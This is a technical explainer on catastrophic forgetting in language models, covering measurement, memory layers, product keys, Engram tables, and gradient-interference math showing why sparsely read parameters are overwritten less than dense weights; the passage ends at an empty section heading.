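# Why sparsely activated memory parameters forget less than dense weights when a language model keeps training

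## What is catastrophic forgetting, and how does it show in a language model?

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's sharp loss of earlier knowledge or skill when it trains on something new. Psychologists first described it in 1989, in a network that learned single-digit sums. It became a practical problem with large language models because developers usually keep training them on new material, such as recent text, another language or a medical specialty. Each round of training can damage abilities the model already had.

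### Parameters, loss and the gradient step

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. A language model takes a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how far those probabilities were from what actually came next. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of how language models can keep learning, write the loss on a text of $T$ tokens as

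$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$. The loss is zero if the model gave probability 1 to every token that came, and it grows as those probabilities shrink.

Training lowers the loss by small steps. The gradient gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. A gradient step moves all the parameters the other way:

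$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_B(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $\mathcal{L}_B$ for the loss on the current data $B$, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The formula doesn't include the earlier data $A$, so nothing corrects a step that helps on $B$ but hurts on $A$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, defines catastrophic forgetting as a loss on $A$ that is far higher after training on $B$ than it was before.

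Most large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two main parts each. Attention lets each token's vector draw on the vectors of the tokens before it. The feed-forward network (FFN) then processes each token separately, through two or three large weight matrices. The 1.3-billion-parameter model in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) has 22 layers, each with an FFN of about 50 million parameters, so the FFNs contain most of the model's parameters. Every token passes through all of them. Weights that are used for every input, and so receive a gradient from every input, are called dense weights. A memory layer, which can replace an FFN, is a large table from which each token reads only a few entries.

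Pretraining is the first and longest run, on a huge body of general text, with the next-token loss above. Continued pretraining uses the same loss on new raw text, such as medical articles or Hungarian web pages. Finetuning trains on a narrower task, often on pairs of instructions and good answers; in full finetuning every parameter may change. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a kind of finetuning that needs fewer resources. It freezes each original matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product $BA$ the model adds to $W$. For a $W$ of 2,048 by 8,192 entries and a rank of 64, the thin matrices have about 655,000 entries against 16.8 million in $W$, or 4%. This report uses "continued training" for all training after pretraining.

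### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the seventeen "ones" sums, 1 + 1 through 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 through 1 + 9, until it answered them all correctly. They then trained the same network on the seventeen "twos" sums. French's 1999 review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of training on the twos. Five rounds later the figure was 1%, and by fifteen rounds the network got none right. At first the network also did much worse on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, even though those sums belong to both sets.

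New learning disturbs old learning in people too, so some interference was expected. In a 1959 study by Barnes and Underwood, subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (*dax* with *regal*), then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first list gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a version of this task, its memory of the first list again collapsed abruptly. The network learned both lists when they trained it on them together, so the collapse came from the order of training, not a lack of capacity.

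Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, instead trained networks to reproduce items presented one after another, then tested whether they could still recognise them. The networks quickly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. Unlike people, they also did not get steadily better with practice at telling studied items from unseen ones. Ratcliff tried several variants, including one with a stock of memories learned beforehand, and none solved these problems.

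Both papers attribute forgetting to using one set of weights for everything. French describes a trained network as a point in the space of all possible weight values where the network gets all the old patterns right. Training on new patterns moves the network to another point, which only has to suit the new ones. He adds that the space has "weight cliffs", where a very small move ruins earlier learning. But sharing weights also lets a network generalise, that is, handle inputs it has never met.

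It is debatable how much the addition result proves. A child who can add does not forget sums with one by practising sums with two, because both follow the same rule. Ruiz-Garcia (2021), in *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer*, built a sixteen-parameter network whose structure follows the carrying procedure for binary addition, and trained it on the ones and then on the twos. Its loss on the ones kept falling during the second stage. So gradient steps do no harm where the same weights suit both old and new data. But Ruiz-Garcia built much of the rule into the network by hand, and much of what a language model stores follows no rule. For example, knowing one country's capital does not help a model learn another's.

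Transformers also suffer from catastrophic forgetting. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a transformer of two million parameters on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as the model learned each new one, much as in 1989.

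### Stability and plasticity

A system that learns must be plastic enough to take in new things and stable enough to keep old ones. According to the article *Adaptive resonance theory*, Grossberg named this the stability-plasticity dilemma in 1980, as a problem for brains. A lookup table with one row per fact is stable because adding a row doesn't change the others, but it can't handle an input that has no row. A network with fully shared weights can generalize to new inputs, but learning a new fact can change what it has already learned.

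In practice, the learning rate is the simplest control. With larger or more numerous update steps, the model learns more from new data but also forgets more of what it knew. Researchers disagree about whether this trade-off is unavoidable. Marek and colleagues argue that a model with spare capacity can fit new data without changing its predictions on old data, provided that the loss also covers the old data (called replay). Their small models that had trained for very long did face the trade-off, because they had no spare capacity.

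### How to measure forgetting

Researchers usually measure forgetting by scoring the model before and after the new training on an unrelated benchmark, called a forgetting probe. MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 school and professional subjects, is a common choice. Others are GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and NaturalQuestions (questions that people typed into a search engine). *Industrial-Instruction* (2026), which describes a model trained on technical reports from industry, explains that this testing is needed because nobody can predict the degree of forgetting from the training method alone.

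Four scores are common measures of forgetting. Accuracy and F1 fall when a model forgets, while negative log-likelihood and perplexity rise. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. F1 gives partial credit for short free answers. It equals $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference answer and recall $R$ is the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer. If the reference is "Walter Hagen" and the model writes "golfer Walter Hagen", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. Negative log-likelihood is the loss defined above, measured on the probe. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average negative log-likelihood per token. A perplexity of 4.5 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among four or five tokens.

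The scores move in opposite directions in an experiment by Lin and colleagues. They fully finetuned a model on 1,000 facts from the quiz collection TriviaQA, one fact at a time, using plain gradient steps at various learning rates. The perplexity column is calculated from their negative log-likelihoods, assuming these are per-token averages in natural logarithms.

| Learning rate | F1 on the new facts | F1 on NaturalQuestions (probe) | Negative log-likelihood on GSM8K (probe) | Perplexity on GSM8K |
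|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 3.5 | 33 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 12 | about 160,000 |

Learning rates below 0.00005 gave the same figures as the first row, so that row is close to the model before finetuning. From the first row to the fourth, each gain on the new facts comes with worse results on both probes. At a rate of 2, the steps are so large that they wreck the model.

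Papers can state a drop in score in percentage points or in relative terms, and the two figures can differ widely. In the table, the fall in F1 from 0.14 to 0.01 is 13 percentage points on a scale of 0 to 100, but a relative drop of about 93% (the difference divided by the starting score). The headline figures of Lin and colleagues are relative. On NaturalQuestions, F1 fell by 89% after full finetuning and by 71% after LoRA, with a stronger optimiser than in the table. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), in which a LoRA variant taught the model Qwen3-8B a programming language for algebra in physics, reports its drop in percentage points. MMLU accuracy fell from 76.5% to 73.9%, which is 2.6 points, or 3.4% in relative terms. Relative and point drops can't be compared directly, and the tests differ too. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing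 earns about 25%, and a model that starts at 76.5% and forgets everything it knew drops by only about two thirds in relative terms.

An average can also hide losses. If a model loses a hundred answers and gains a hundred others, its accuracy stands still. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compare question by question and count those that were right before and wrong after. They then subtract the flips that guessing alone would produce. With $k$ options and accuracies $\bar a^{\text{pre}}$ and $\bar a^{\text{post}}$, that share is

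$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,\bigl(1-\bar a^{\text{post}}\bigr)$$

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and no wrong answer turns right. The first factor, the share of lucky hits before training, is 0.2/3, or 6.7%. Multiplied by the 30% of wrong answers afterwards it gives 2%, which leaves 8 of the 10 points as real forgetting. (The paper puts the result at about 6, which its own formula does not yield.)

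A lower score does not show that the knowledge is gone from the weights, so the claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that the loss is irreversible without retraining is too strong as a general statement. French reports that Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network needed to relearn what it had lost. Relearning was often very quick, which suggests that much of the old solution was still there, though later work found cases where it was not. Language models sometimes score lower only because the form of their answers has changed. Harmon and colleagues saw models specialised in programming wrap their answers to ordinary questions in code, where the scoring software could not find them.

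### Forgetting in current models

Chen and colleagues, who review work from 2020 to early 2026, still count catastrophic forgetting among the critical limits of large language models. They also compare methods by measuring how far each task's score falls from its best during training to its final value, averaged over tasks. When they trained T5-Large on one task after another with simple LoRA, it lost 40 points, while the best method lost 9. T5-Large dates from 2019, so these figures are weak evidence about newer models.

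Studies of newer models disagree about how much they forget. *Made in Hungary* (2026) compares models, including Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, before and after continued pretraining to adapt them to Hungarian, and finds losses on almost every general benchmark. Qwen3-4B's largest loss was in writing code. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help* (2026) reports no catastrophic forgetting on general German-language benchmarks after training on clinical text, and sometimes a small gain. Harmon and colleagues examined almost thirty pairs of models before and after common kinds of further training, and found mostly low to moderate forgetting, with less in larger models.

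Part of the disagreement comes from the training settings and the tests used to measure forgetting. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), forgetting became catastrophic above a certain learning rate, while well-chosen settings gave similar gains on the new task with little or no forgetting, including in a model with 14 billion parameters. Most of the damage appeared on tasks where the model had to write something, such as code or a mathematical solution. Scores on MMLU and similar tests stayed fairly steady, so a study that uses only MMLU can miss most of the harm.

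Results with LoRA show that training fewer parameters does not always reduce forgetting. LoRA trained only 0.5% of the physics-code model's parameters, and the model lost at most 2.6 points on any of three probes. But a LoRA model lost 71% of its NaturalQuestions score after training on Lin and colleagues' trivia facts, and when Marek and colleagues finetuned a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text, LoRA learned less than full finetuning and forgot more. LoRA's added matrices are small, but every token passes through them, so an adjustment for one fact changes the computation for all the others. A memory layer's trainable table may be very large, but few inputs use any one entry.

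## How does a memory layer store knowledge, and how few parameters does one token use?

Each entry, or slot, in a memory layer's table has a key and a value, both trainable vectors. The keys determine which slots a token reads, and the layer adds the values from those slots to the token's vector. In *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019), Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues replaced the FFN with such a table in up to three layers of a transformer.

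An ordinary FFN works similarly on a smaller scale. It compares the token's vector with every row of its first matrix, which act much like keys, and the results set how much each row of its last matrix contributes to the output. *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* (2024) describes attention, the FFN and the memory layer as one operation, in which a query scores keys and the scores weight values. Attention calculates its keys and values from the current text, while in an FFN or a memory layer they are trained parameters. An FFN has a few thousand rows, whereas a memory layer may have a million slots or more.

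### One lookup, step by step

Let $x$ be a token's vector of $n$ numbers as it arrives from the attention part of the layer. The table has $N$ slots, with keys $K_1,\dots,K_N$ and values $V_1,\dots,V_N$. The layer handles each token separately. In the version that Lin and colleagues use, it takes five steps:

1. A trained matrix projects the token's vector to a query, $q = W_q x$.
2. The layer takes the dot product of the query with each key (it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results). It keeps the $k$ slots with the highest scores, $I = \operatorname{TopK}(Kq, k)$.
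3. A softmax turns these $k$ scores into positive weights that add up to 1: $s_i = e^{K_i\cdot q} / \sum_{j\in I} e^{K_j\cdot q}$.
4. The layer adds up the $k$ values, each multiplied by its weight: $y = \sum_{i\in I} s_i V_i$.
5. A gate adjusts the result to the context: $\text{output} = W_2^{\top}\bigl(y \odot \operatorname{silu}(W_1^{\top}x)\bigr)$.

For example, with $k = 3$ and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In the gate, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number, and $\operatorname{silu}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ is close to zero when $z$ is strongly negative and close to $z$ when it is strongly positive. The gate can therefore switch off parts of $y$ that do not suit the token's context. The matrix $W_2$ maps the result back to $n$ numbers, and the model adds it to $x$.

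A layer usually runs several lookups, called heads, for the same token. In the design of Lample and colleagues, each head has its own query projection and keys, but all heads read the same table of values, and the layer adds up their results. The researchers saw very little overlap between the slots that two heads chose for one token.

A memory layer stores one fact across many slots. Lin and colleagues took trivia facts, each in several paraphrases, and looked for slots that the model read both in every paraphrase and in the matching quiz question. They typically found between 100 and 500 such slots per fact.

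### Product keys

The second step takes the most computation. With 1,048,576 slots and queries of 512 numbers, a plain search needs more than 500 million multiplications per token and head. The product keys of Lample and colleagues cut this by a factor of about a thousand.

The layer keeps two sets of 1,024 half-keys, each 256 numbers long. Each slot's key combines one half-key $c_a$ from the first set with one half-key $c'_b$ from the second, so 2,048 half-keys address 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 slots. The first half-key gives the slot's row in a square grid, and the second gives its column. For example, the slot at row 3 and column 7 is slot 3 × 1,024 + 7 = 3,079.

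The layer splits the query into halves $q_1$ and $q_2$. The score of a slot is then a sum of two smaller scores:

$$K_{(a,b)}\cdot q = c_a\cdot q_1 + c'_b\cdot q_2$$

So the layer compares $q_1$ with the 1,024 half-keys in the first set and $q_2$ with the 1,024 in the second. For $k = 32$, it keeps the 32 highest-scoring half-keys from each set and forms all 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs. It then adds the two scores in each pair and keeps the 32 pairs with the highest sums.

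This shortcut finds exactly the same slots as a full search. If a slot's first half-key is not among the best 32 of its set, pairing each of those 32 with the slot's second half-key gives 32 slots with higher scores, so the slot cannot be in the top 32.

The comparisons take 2 × 1,024 × 256 = 524,288 multiplications. In tests with a small transformer and a million slots, the model processed 35,700 words per second with product keys and 1,200 with full keys. With product keys, a table of a million slots was about as fast as one of 16,000, because the time depends on how many values a token reads and hardly changes with the size of the table.

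A slot that no query selects takes up space but stores nothing. At first the million-slot memory used 26% of its slots, and its perplexity of 19.8 was no better than a fully used memory a quarter of the size. Lample and colleagues then normalised the queries, which spread them more evenly over the keys. The share of slots in use rose to 80% and perplexity fell to 18.0.

### What changed to scale it up

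The main experiments in 2019 used about 262,000 slots. *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) made several changes that allowed 64 million slots with 128 billion parameters, attached to a model with 1.3 billion.

They split the table across GPUs, the chips on which models train, so that each GPU holds a slice of every value vector. They also rewrote the code for the weighted sum. A memory layer does little arithmetic, so its speed depends on how fast the chip can fetch numbers from its own memory. The standard routine fetched fewer than 400 gigabytes per second. The new one reached 3 terabytes per second, close to the hardware's limit, and made the whole operation about six times faster. They also added the gate in step 5, and normalised queries and keys when training became unstable.

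Letting three layers read from one shared table adds no slots, and it lowered the training loss from 2.11 with a single memory layer to 2.06. With six memory layers the loss was back at 2.11. Each memory layer replaces a dense FFN, and a model evidently needs both kinds of layer.

The larger tables mostly improved factual recall. The 1.3-billion-parameter model answered 7.8% of NaturalQuestions correctly without a memory, 13.7% with a million slots and 20.8% with 64 million. Llama 2 7B, a dense model that used ten times the computation and twice the training text, reached 25.1%.

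### The count for one token

The model of Lin and colleagues has one memory layer, the twelfth of 22. Its table has about a million slots, each with a value of 1,024 numbers, and it uses four heads with $k = 32$. One token therefore reads

$$4 \times 32 = 128 \text{ slots out of } 1{,}048{,}576, \text{ or about } 0.012\%$$

and slightly fewer if two heads pick the same slot. Their text gives 1,024 slots per token, which does not follow from these settings. Their figure of 32,768 active parameters counts one head only, and all four heads together read 131,072 value parameters. That is still 384 times fewer than the 50 million in the FFN that the memory layer replaced.

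But only the layer's table is used sparsely. Every token uses all of the gate matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, which have 2,048 × 1,024 entries each at the sizes in the formulas. Together they contain 4.2 million parameters, 32 times as many as the values read for one token.

Sparsity also varies between models. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, added memory layers with 16,384 slots each to a small existing model. With four heads and $k = 16$, a token reads 64 slots in each layer, or 0.39%. That share is 32 times as large as in Lin and colleagues' model.

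### Which parts receive gradients

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$, the weighted sum from step 4. For one token and one head, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial V_i} = s_i\,g, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial K_i} = s_i\,\bigl((V_i - y)\cdot g\bigr)\,q \qquad \text{for } i \in I$$

and zero for every slot outside $I$. A value that the token did not read has no gradient, so the token does not overwrite it. Among the values that it did read, those with the highest weights move most. A key moves towards the query if a larger weight for its slot would have lowered the loss, and away from it otherwise.

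With product keys, the gradient for a key goes to its two half-keys, which are updated much less sparsely than the values. The 32 slots a head selects can involve up to 32 of the 1,024 half-keys in each set (3%), but only 0.003% of the values. Each half-key also belongs to 1,024 slots, so changing it for one token alters how all of those slots score on later queries. The query projection $W_q$ and the two gate matrices are dense and receive a gradient from every token.

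Only the values, then, are sparse enough for a very local update. This fits with the sparse stage of finetuning, in which both Lin and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues freeze the keys and the query projection and train only the values. Gupta and colleagues, whose memory layers started from scratch, first trained all the memory parameters on general text.

A training step adds up the gradients of all the tokens in a batch, the set of texts the model processes together. In one of Lin and colleagues' experiments, a batch had 64 sequences of 64 tokens, which required up to 524,288 reads, many of them of the same slots. A whole batch therefore updates a much larger share of the memory than the 0.012% for a single token.

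Because a given value rarely receives a gradient, Lample and colleagues gave the values a learning rate four times that of the other parameters.

### Larger units: experts and fetched blocks

The memory layer is one of several designs that activate only part of a model at a time, and these differ mainly in the size of the part. In a mixture of experts (MoE), the part is an expert, which is a small FFN, and a router picks a few experts for each token. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes a recent example, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 512 routed experts per layer and uses 10 of them for each token. At the dimensions given there, an expert has 3 × 2,560 × 640 parameters, or about 4.9 million, which is nearly 5,000 times the size of one of Lin and colleagues' value vectors.

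Some evidence suggests that small units store facts better. Berges and colleagues tested an MoE with about as many parameters as the 1.3-billion-parameter model with a million memory slots. The MoE answered 8.1% of NaturalQuestions correctly, compared with 7.8% for the dense model and 13.7% for the model with memory. PEER, which uses very small experts each made of a pair of vectors, reached 12.3%. But the MoE had only four experts per layer and used one at a time, so the result is weak evidence about current MoEs with hundreds of experts.

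Another approach is to choose parameters once for a whole document. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) sorted 3.2 billion training documents by content into 16 clusters, then repeatedly split each cluster into 16 smaller ones until they had 65,536. Each cluster has its own block of parameters, which widens the model's FFNs. For each document, the model loads the blocks of the clusters that match it best. In one version, a model of 160 million parameters loads 18 million more, 0.4% of a bank of 4.6 billion, and uses them for every token of the document. A block at the third level is used 1/4,096 as often as the ordinary weights. The clusters are fixed before training starts, so training cannot change which documents share a block.

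### Engram, a table addressed by word sequences

Engram, which Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, has the smallest units. It has no learned keys. The last few tokens of the text directly determine which rows of the table the model reads. They reasoned that ordinary models use several layers to recognise fixed phrases. In an earlier study they cite, a model needed about six layers to get from "Wales" to "Diana, Princess of Wales".

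Engram first maps spelling variants of a token, such as "Apple" and "apple", to the same number. At position $t$ it takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, $g_{t,2}$ and $g_{t,3}$. At "Wales" these would be "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales". Eight hash functions then turn each sequence into eight row numbers, one for each of eight tables. A hash function is a fixed formula whose results look random but are always the same for the same input. For sequence length $n$ and hash function $m$, the row is

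$$e_{t,n,m} = E_{n,m}\bigl[\varphi_{n,m}(g_{t,n})\bigr]$$

where $E_{n,m}$ is the table and $\varphi_{n,m}$ the hash function. Engram joins the 16 rows end to end into one vector $e_t$. A gate then decides how much of it to use, given the token's current vector $h_t$ of $d$ numbers:

$$\alpha_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{RMSNorm}(h_t)\cdot \operatorname{RMSNorm}(W_K e_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \tilde v_t = \alpha_t\, W_V e_t$$

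Here $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard size, and $W_K$ and $W_V$ are trained matrices. A small filter mixes in the results from a few preceding tokens, and the model then adds the output to the token's vector.

The gate matters because a phrase's rows are the same in every context, and because unrelated phrases can share a row. *TF-Engram* (2026) criticises this sharing because the row then receives training signals from all of those phrases. With eight hash functions, two phrases that share one row will seldom share the other seven. The gate can also suppress a poor match. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the gate's value in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?". It was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers".

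The gate works best with some context, but the lookup saves the most work if it comes early. In tests on a 12-layer model, Cheng and colleagues found that the second layer was the best place for a single Engram module. Placing it there also lets a computer fetch the rows from ordinary, cheaper memory while the first layer is running, because the row numbers depend only on the text. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) gives this as the reason for putting the table at layer 2. A memory layer can't fetch ahead like this, because its query depends on what the earlier layers have calculated.

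Two released models use tables of this kind. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion ordinary parameters and 196 billion in Engram. The model also looks up four-token sequences, so each token reads 24 rows of 256 numbers in each of two layers. According to *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026), the table in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 320 million rows of 160 numbers, and each token reads 16 rows.

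These tables store much of the models' factual knowledge. When Chen, Li and colleagues set the tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to zero, the model lost 36.8 points on PopQA, a test about little-known people and things. That was more than two thirds of its score. Its answers were still well formed, but the facts were wrong. With Engram switched off, an earlier 27-billion-parameter model kept 29% of its score on TriviaQA but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the text contains the answer. Cheng and colleagues note that some of the loss may come from running the models in a way that was not used in training. Even so, such a large gap between the two kinds of test is hard to explain unless the table stores facts.

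The designs compare as follows. The figures for the memory layer and Engram count only the tables, without the dense matrices around them.

| Design and example | Unit | Parameters per unit | What selects it | In use at once | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense FFN (Lin and colleagues' model) | the whole layer | 50 million | nothing, it is always on | all | 100% |
| MoE (one layer of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next) | expert | 4.9 million | a router, for each token | 10 of 512 | 2% |
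| Fetched blocks (Pouransari and colleagues' 160-million-parameter model) | block | 0.9 to 14 million | the content of the document | 3 blocks | 0.4% |
| Memory layer (Lin and colleagues' model) | slot | 1,024 | learned keys, for each token | 128 of about 1 million | 0.012% |
| Engram (one layer of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) | row | 256 | the last two to four tokens | 24 of about 380 million | 0.000006% |

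Some units are used often even though each token uses only a small share of them. In a sample of 115 million tokens, the two-token rows that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reads at "The" in the Pianoplayers question came up about half a million times, while the rows for the book's title came up at most 15 times.

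## Why are rarely activated parameters overwritten less than dense weights?

A training step on one text can raise or lower the loss on another only through parameters that affect both. All texts share the dense weights, but two texts may have few or no memory slots in common.

### The effect of one step on another example

Suppose a model already handles an old example $o$, with loss $L_o$, and now takes a gradient step on a new example $n$. The step moves each parameter $\theta_j$ by $-\eta\,\partial L_n/\partial\theta_j$. If the step is small, the old loss changes by the distance each parameter moved, times the sensitivity of the old loss to that parameter, summed over all parameters:

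$$\Delta L_o \approx -\eta \sum_j \frac{\partial L_o}{\partial \theta_j}\,\frac{\partial L_n}{\partial \theta_j} = -\eta\,\nabla L_o\cdot\nabla L_n$$

This change is the interference of the new example with the old one. The step lowers the old example's loss where the two derivatives have the same sign and raises it where the signs differ. With a learning rate of 0.1, a parameter whose derivative is 0.3 for the old example and −0.2 for the new one adds 0.006 to the old loss. A parameter with a zero derivative for either example adds nothing.

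The formula uses the slopes at the starting point, so it holds for small steps, and one has to reapply it at each step of a long run. It also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas some other optimisers move parameters even when their gradient is zero.

### Dense weights: overlap times agreement

Consider one weight matrix $W$, which turns a vector of activations $a$ into an output $z = Wa$. Let $\delta = \partial L/\partial z$ be the error signal, the direction in which a change of the output would raise the loss fastest. The gradient for the weight in row $r$ and column $c$ is then $\delta_r a_c$. Put into the formula above, the sum over all weights splits into two factors:

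$$\Delta L_o \approx -\eta\,(a_o\cdot a_n)\,(\delta_o\cdot\delta_n)$$

The first factor, the overlap, measures how much the two inputs activate the same columns of the matrix, and how strongly. The second measures whether the two examples call for similar changes in the output. If either factor is zero, the step on the new example does not affect the old one. Texts contain many tokens, so the full effect is a sum over all pairs of one old and one new token.

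The same arithmetic works for a whole training run. Each step adds a multiple of $\delta_t a_t^{\top}$ to the matrix, so after $T$ steps its output for the old input is

$$W_T\,a_o = W_0\,a_o - \eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}(a_t\cdot a_o)\,\delta_t$$

*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this identity to show that a linear layer trained by gradient descent is equivalent to a key-value memory. The keys are all the training inputs, and the values are the corresponding error signals. A dense matrix therefore behaves like a table with one slot for every training token, and each query reads all the slots, weighted by its overlap with their keys. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) concludes that such layers never forget, although access to a memory may be lost for a time. The old error signal is still in the sum, but later ones can outweigh it.

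In practice, the overlap between two inputs to a dense layer is rarely close to zero. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, break down the interference between two tokens across a whole language model. For the output layer, they get exactly the product above. For the layers below, they approximate it by a sum of similarities between the tokens' internal vectors, multiplied by the agreement between the error signals inside the model. They found that these similarities are usually positive, because a model's internal vectors all point in roughly the same direction. A training step on one token therefore usually affects the other, and the agreement between the error signals determines whether it helps or hurts.

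### Memory values: only shared slots count

In a memory layer, the softmax weights $s_i$ take the place of the activations, and the table of values takes the place of the matrix. A value's gradient is $s_i g$ if the token read it and zero otherwise, with $g$ as the error signal. Let $I_o$ and $I_n$ be the sets of slots that the old and the new token read. Then

$$\Delta L_o \approx -\eta\Bigl(\sum_{i\in I_o\cap I_n} s_i^{o}\,s_i^{n}\Bigr)(g_o\cdot g_n)$$

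Only slots that both tokens read contribute to the sum. If they share no slots, the step has no effect on the old example through the values, however large the error signals are.

*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adopts memory layers for this reason, as a way to make updates free of interference. This holds only for the values, and only when two inputs share no slots. The dense formula still applies to the query projection and the gate whenever they train.

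### How many slots do two tokens share?

Take the memory layer of Lin and colleagues, in which a token reads 128 of 1,048,576 slots, and suppose that each token picked its slots at random. Each of the old token's 128 slots would have a chance of 128 in 1,048,576 of being among the new token's. On average the two would share

$$\frac{128\times128}{1{,}048{,}576} = \frac{1}{64}\ \text{of a slot}$$

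About 98.4% of token pairs would share no slots. If all the weights are equal, a pair that shares one slot has 1/128 of the overlap that a token has with itself, and the average over all pairs is 1/8,192. Two inputs to a dense layer whose activations have a similarity of 0.5 (on the same scale, where 1 means identical) overlap about 4,000 times as much as the average pair.

Sparse reading makes updates rare but does not prevent them. In a stream of a million tokens, random reads would update each slot about 122 times, whereas a dense weight would receive a gradient from all million tokens.

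Real reads are far from random, because the model learns the keys and the queries. Inputs with similar meaning have similar queries, which select many of the same slots. If slots were selected at random, three texts of 20 tokens each would have about 0.015 slots in common. Lin and colleagues counted 100 to 500 for one fact in different wordings.

Tokens also read some slots more often than others. If a fraction $p_i$ of all tokens reads slot $i$, two tokens share $\sum_i p_i^2$ slots on average, so popular slots contribute disproportionately to the overlap. If half of all tokens read the same ten slots out of the million, those ten alone would give two tokens an average of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 slots in common, 160 times the overlap expected if tokens read slots at random. Lin and colleagues suspect that some slots do serve general purposes, such as predicting syntax. Knowledge in those slots has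 little more protection from overwriting than knowledge in a dense layer.

### Why the effect is usually harmful

So far the error signals could agree or disagree. For the output layer, one can work out which is likelier. This layer gives every word in the vocabulary a score, its logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. (The words here are strictly tokens.) The error signal for a word is the probability that the model gave it, minus 1 if the word actually came next. A step on a new example therefore raises the logit of the word that came and lowers the logits of all others, in proportion to their probabilities. If the old example has the stored word $y$, its logit changes by

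$$\Delta z_o(y) = -\eta\,(a_o\cdot a_n)\,p_n(y)$$

where $p_n(y)$ is the probability of that word in the new context. Two arbitrary examples seldom have the same next word, so the stored word is nearly always among those that the step pushes down.

The change in the old loss takes in all the words. With $p_o$ and $p_n$ for the probabilities in the two contexts, $y_o$ for the stored word and $y_n$ for a different new word, it is

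$$\Delta L_o \approx \eta\,(a_o\cdot a_n)\Bigl[p_o(y_n) + p_n(y_o) - \sum_w p_o(w)\,p_n(w)\Bigr]$$

The first two terms are harmful because they make the new word more likely in the old context and the stored word less likely there. The third term helps because training on either example lowers the probability of the same wrong words.

Suppose a model completes "The capital of Chile is" with probabilities of 0.90 for Santiago, 0.05 for Lima and 0.05 for Quito. It then trains on "The capital of Peru is Lima", where it had given Lima 0.2, Santiago 0.3 and Quito 0.5. The term in brackets is 0.05 + 0.3 − 0.305 = 0.045. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an overlap of 0.5, the step lowers Santiago's logit in the sentence about Chile by 0.015, raises Lima's by 0.04, and increases the loss on that sentence by 0.00225. If both sentences had the same answer, the term in brackets would be smaller by 1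 and the step would reduce the loss on Chile.

When the model is almost certain of the stored word, the bracket is close to zero because $p_n(y_o)$ then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The loss on a well-learned fact therefore hardly changes at first, even while later training steps shrink the right answer's logit lead. The loss rises noticeably only when that lead is nearly gone, so logits are a better measure of gradual forgetting.

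### Two theorems on forgetting

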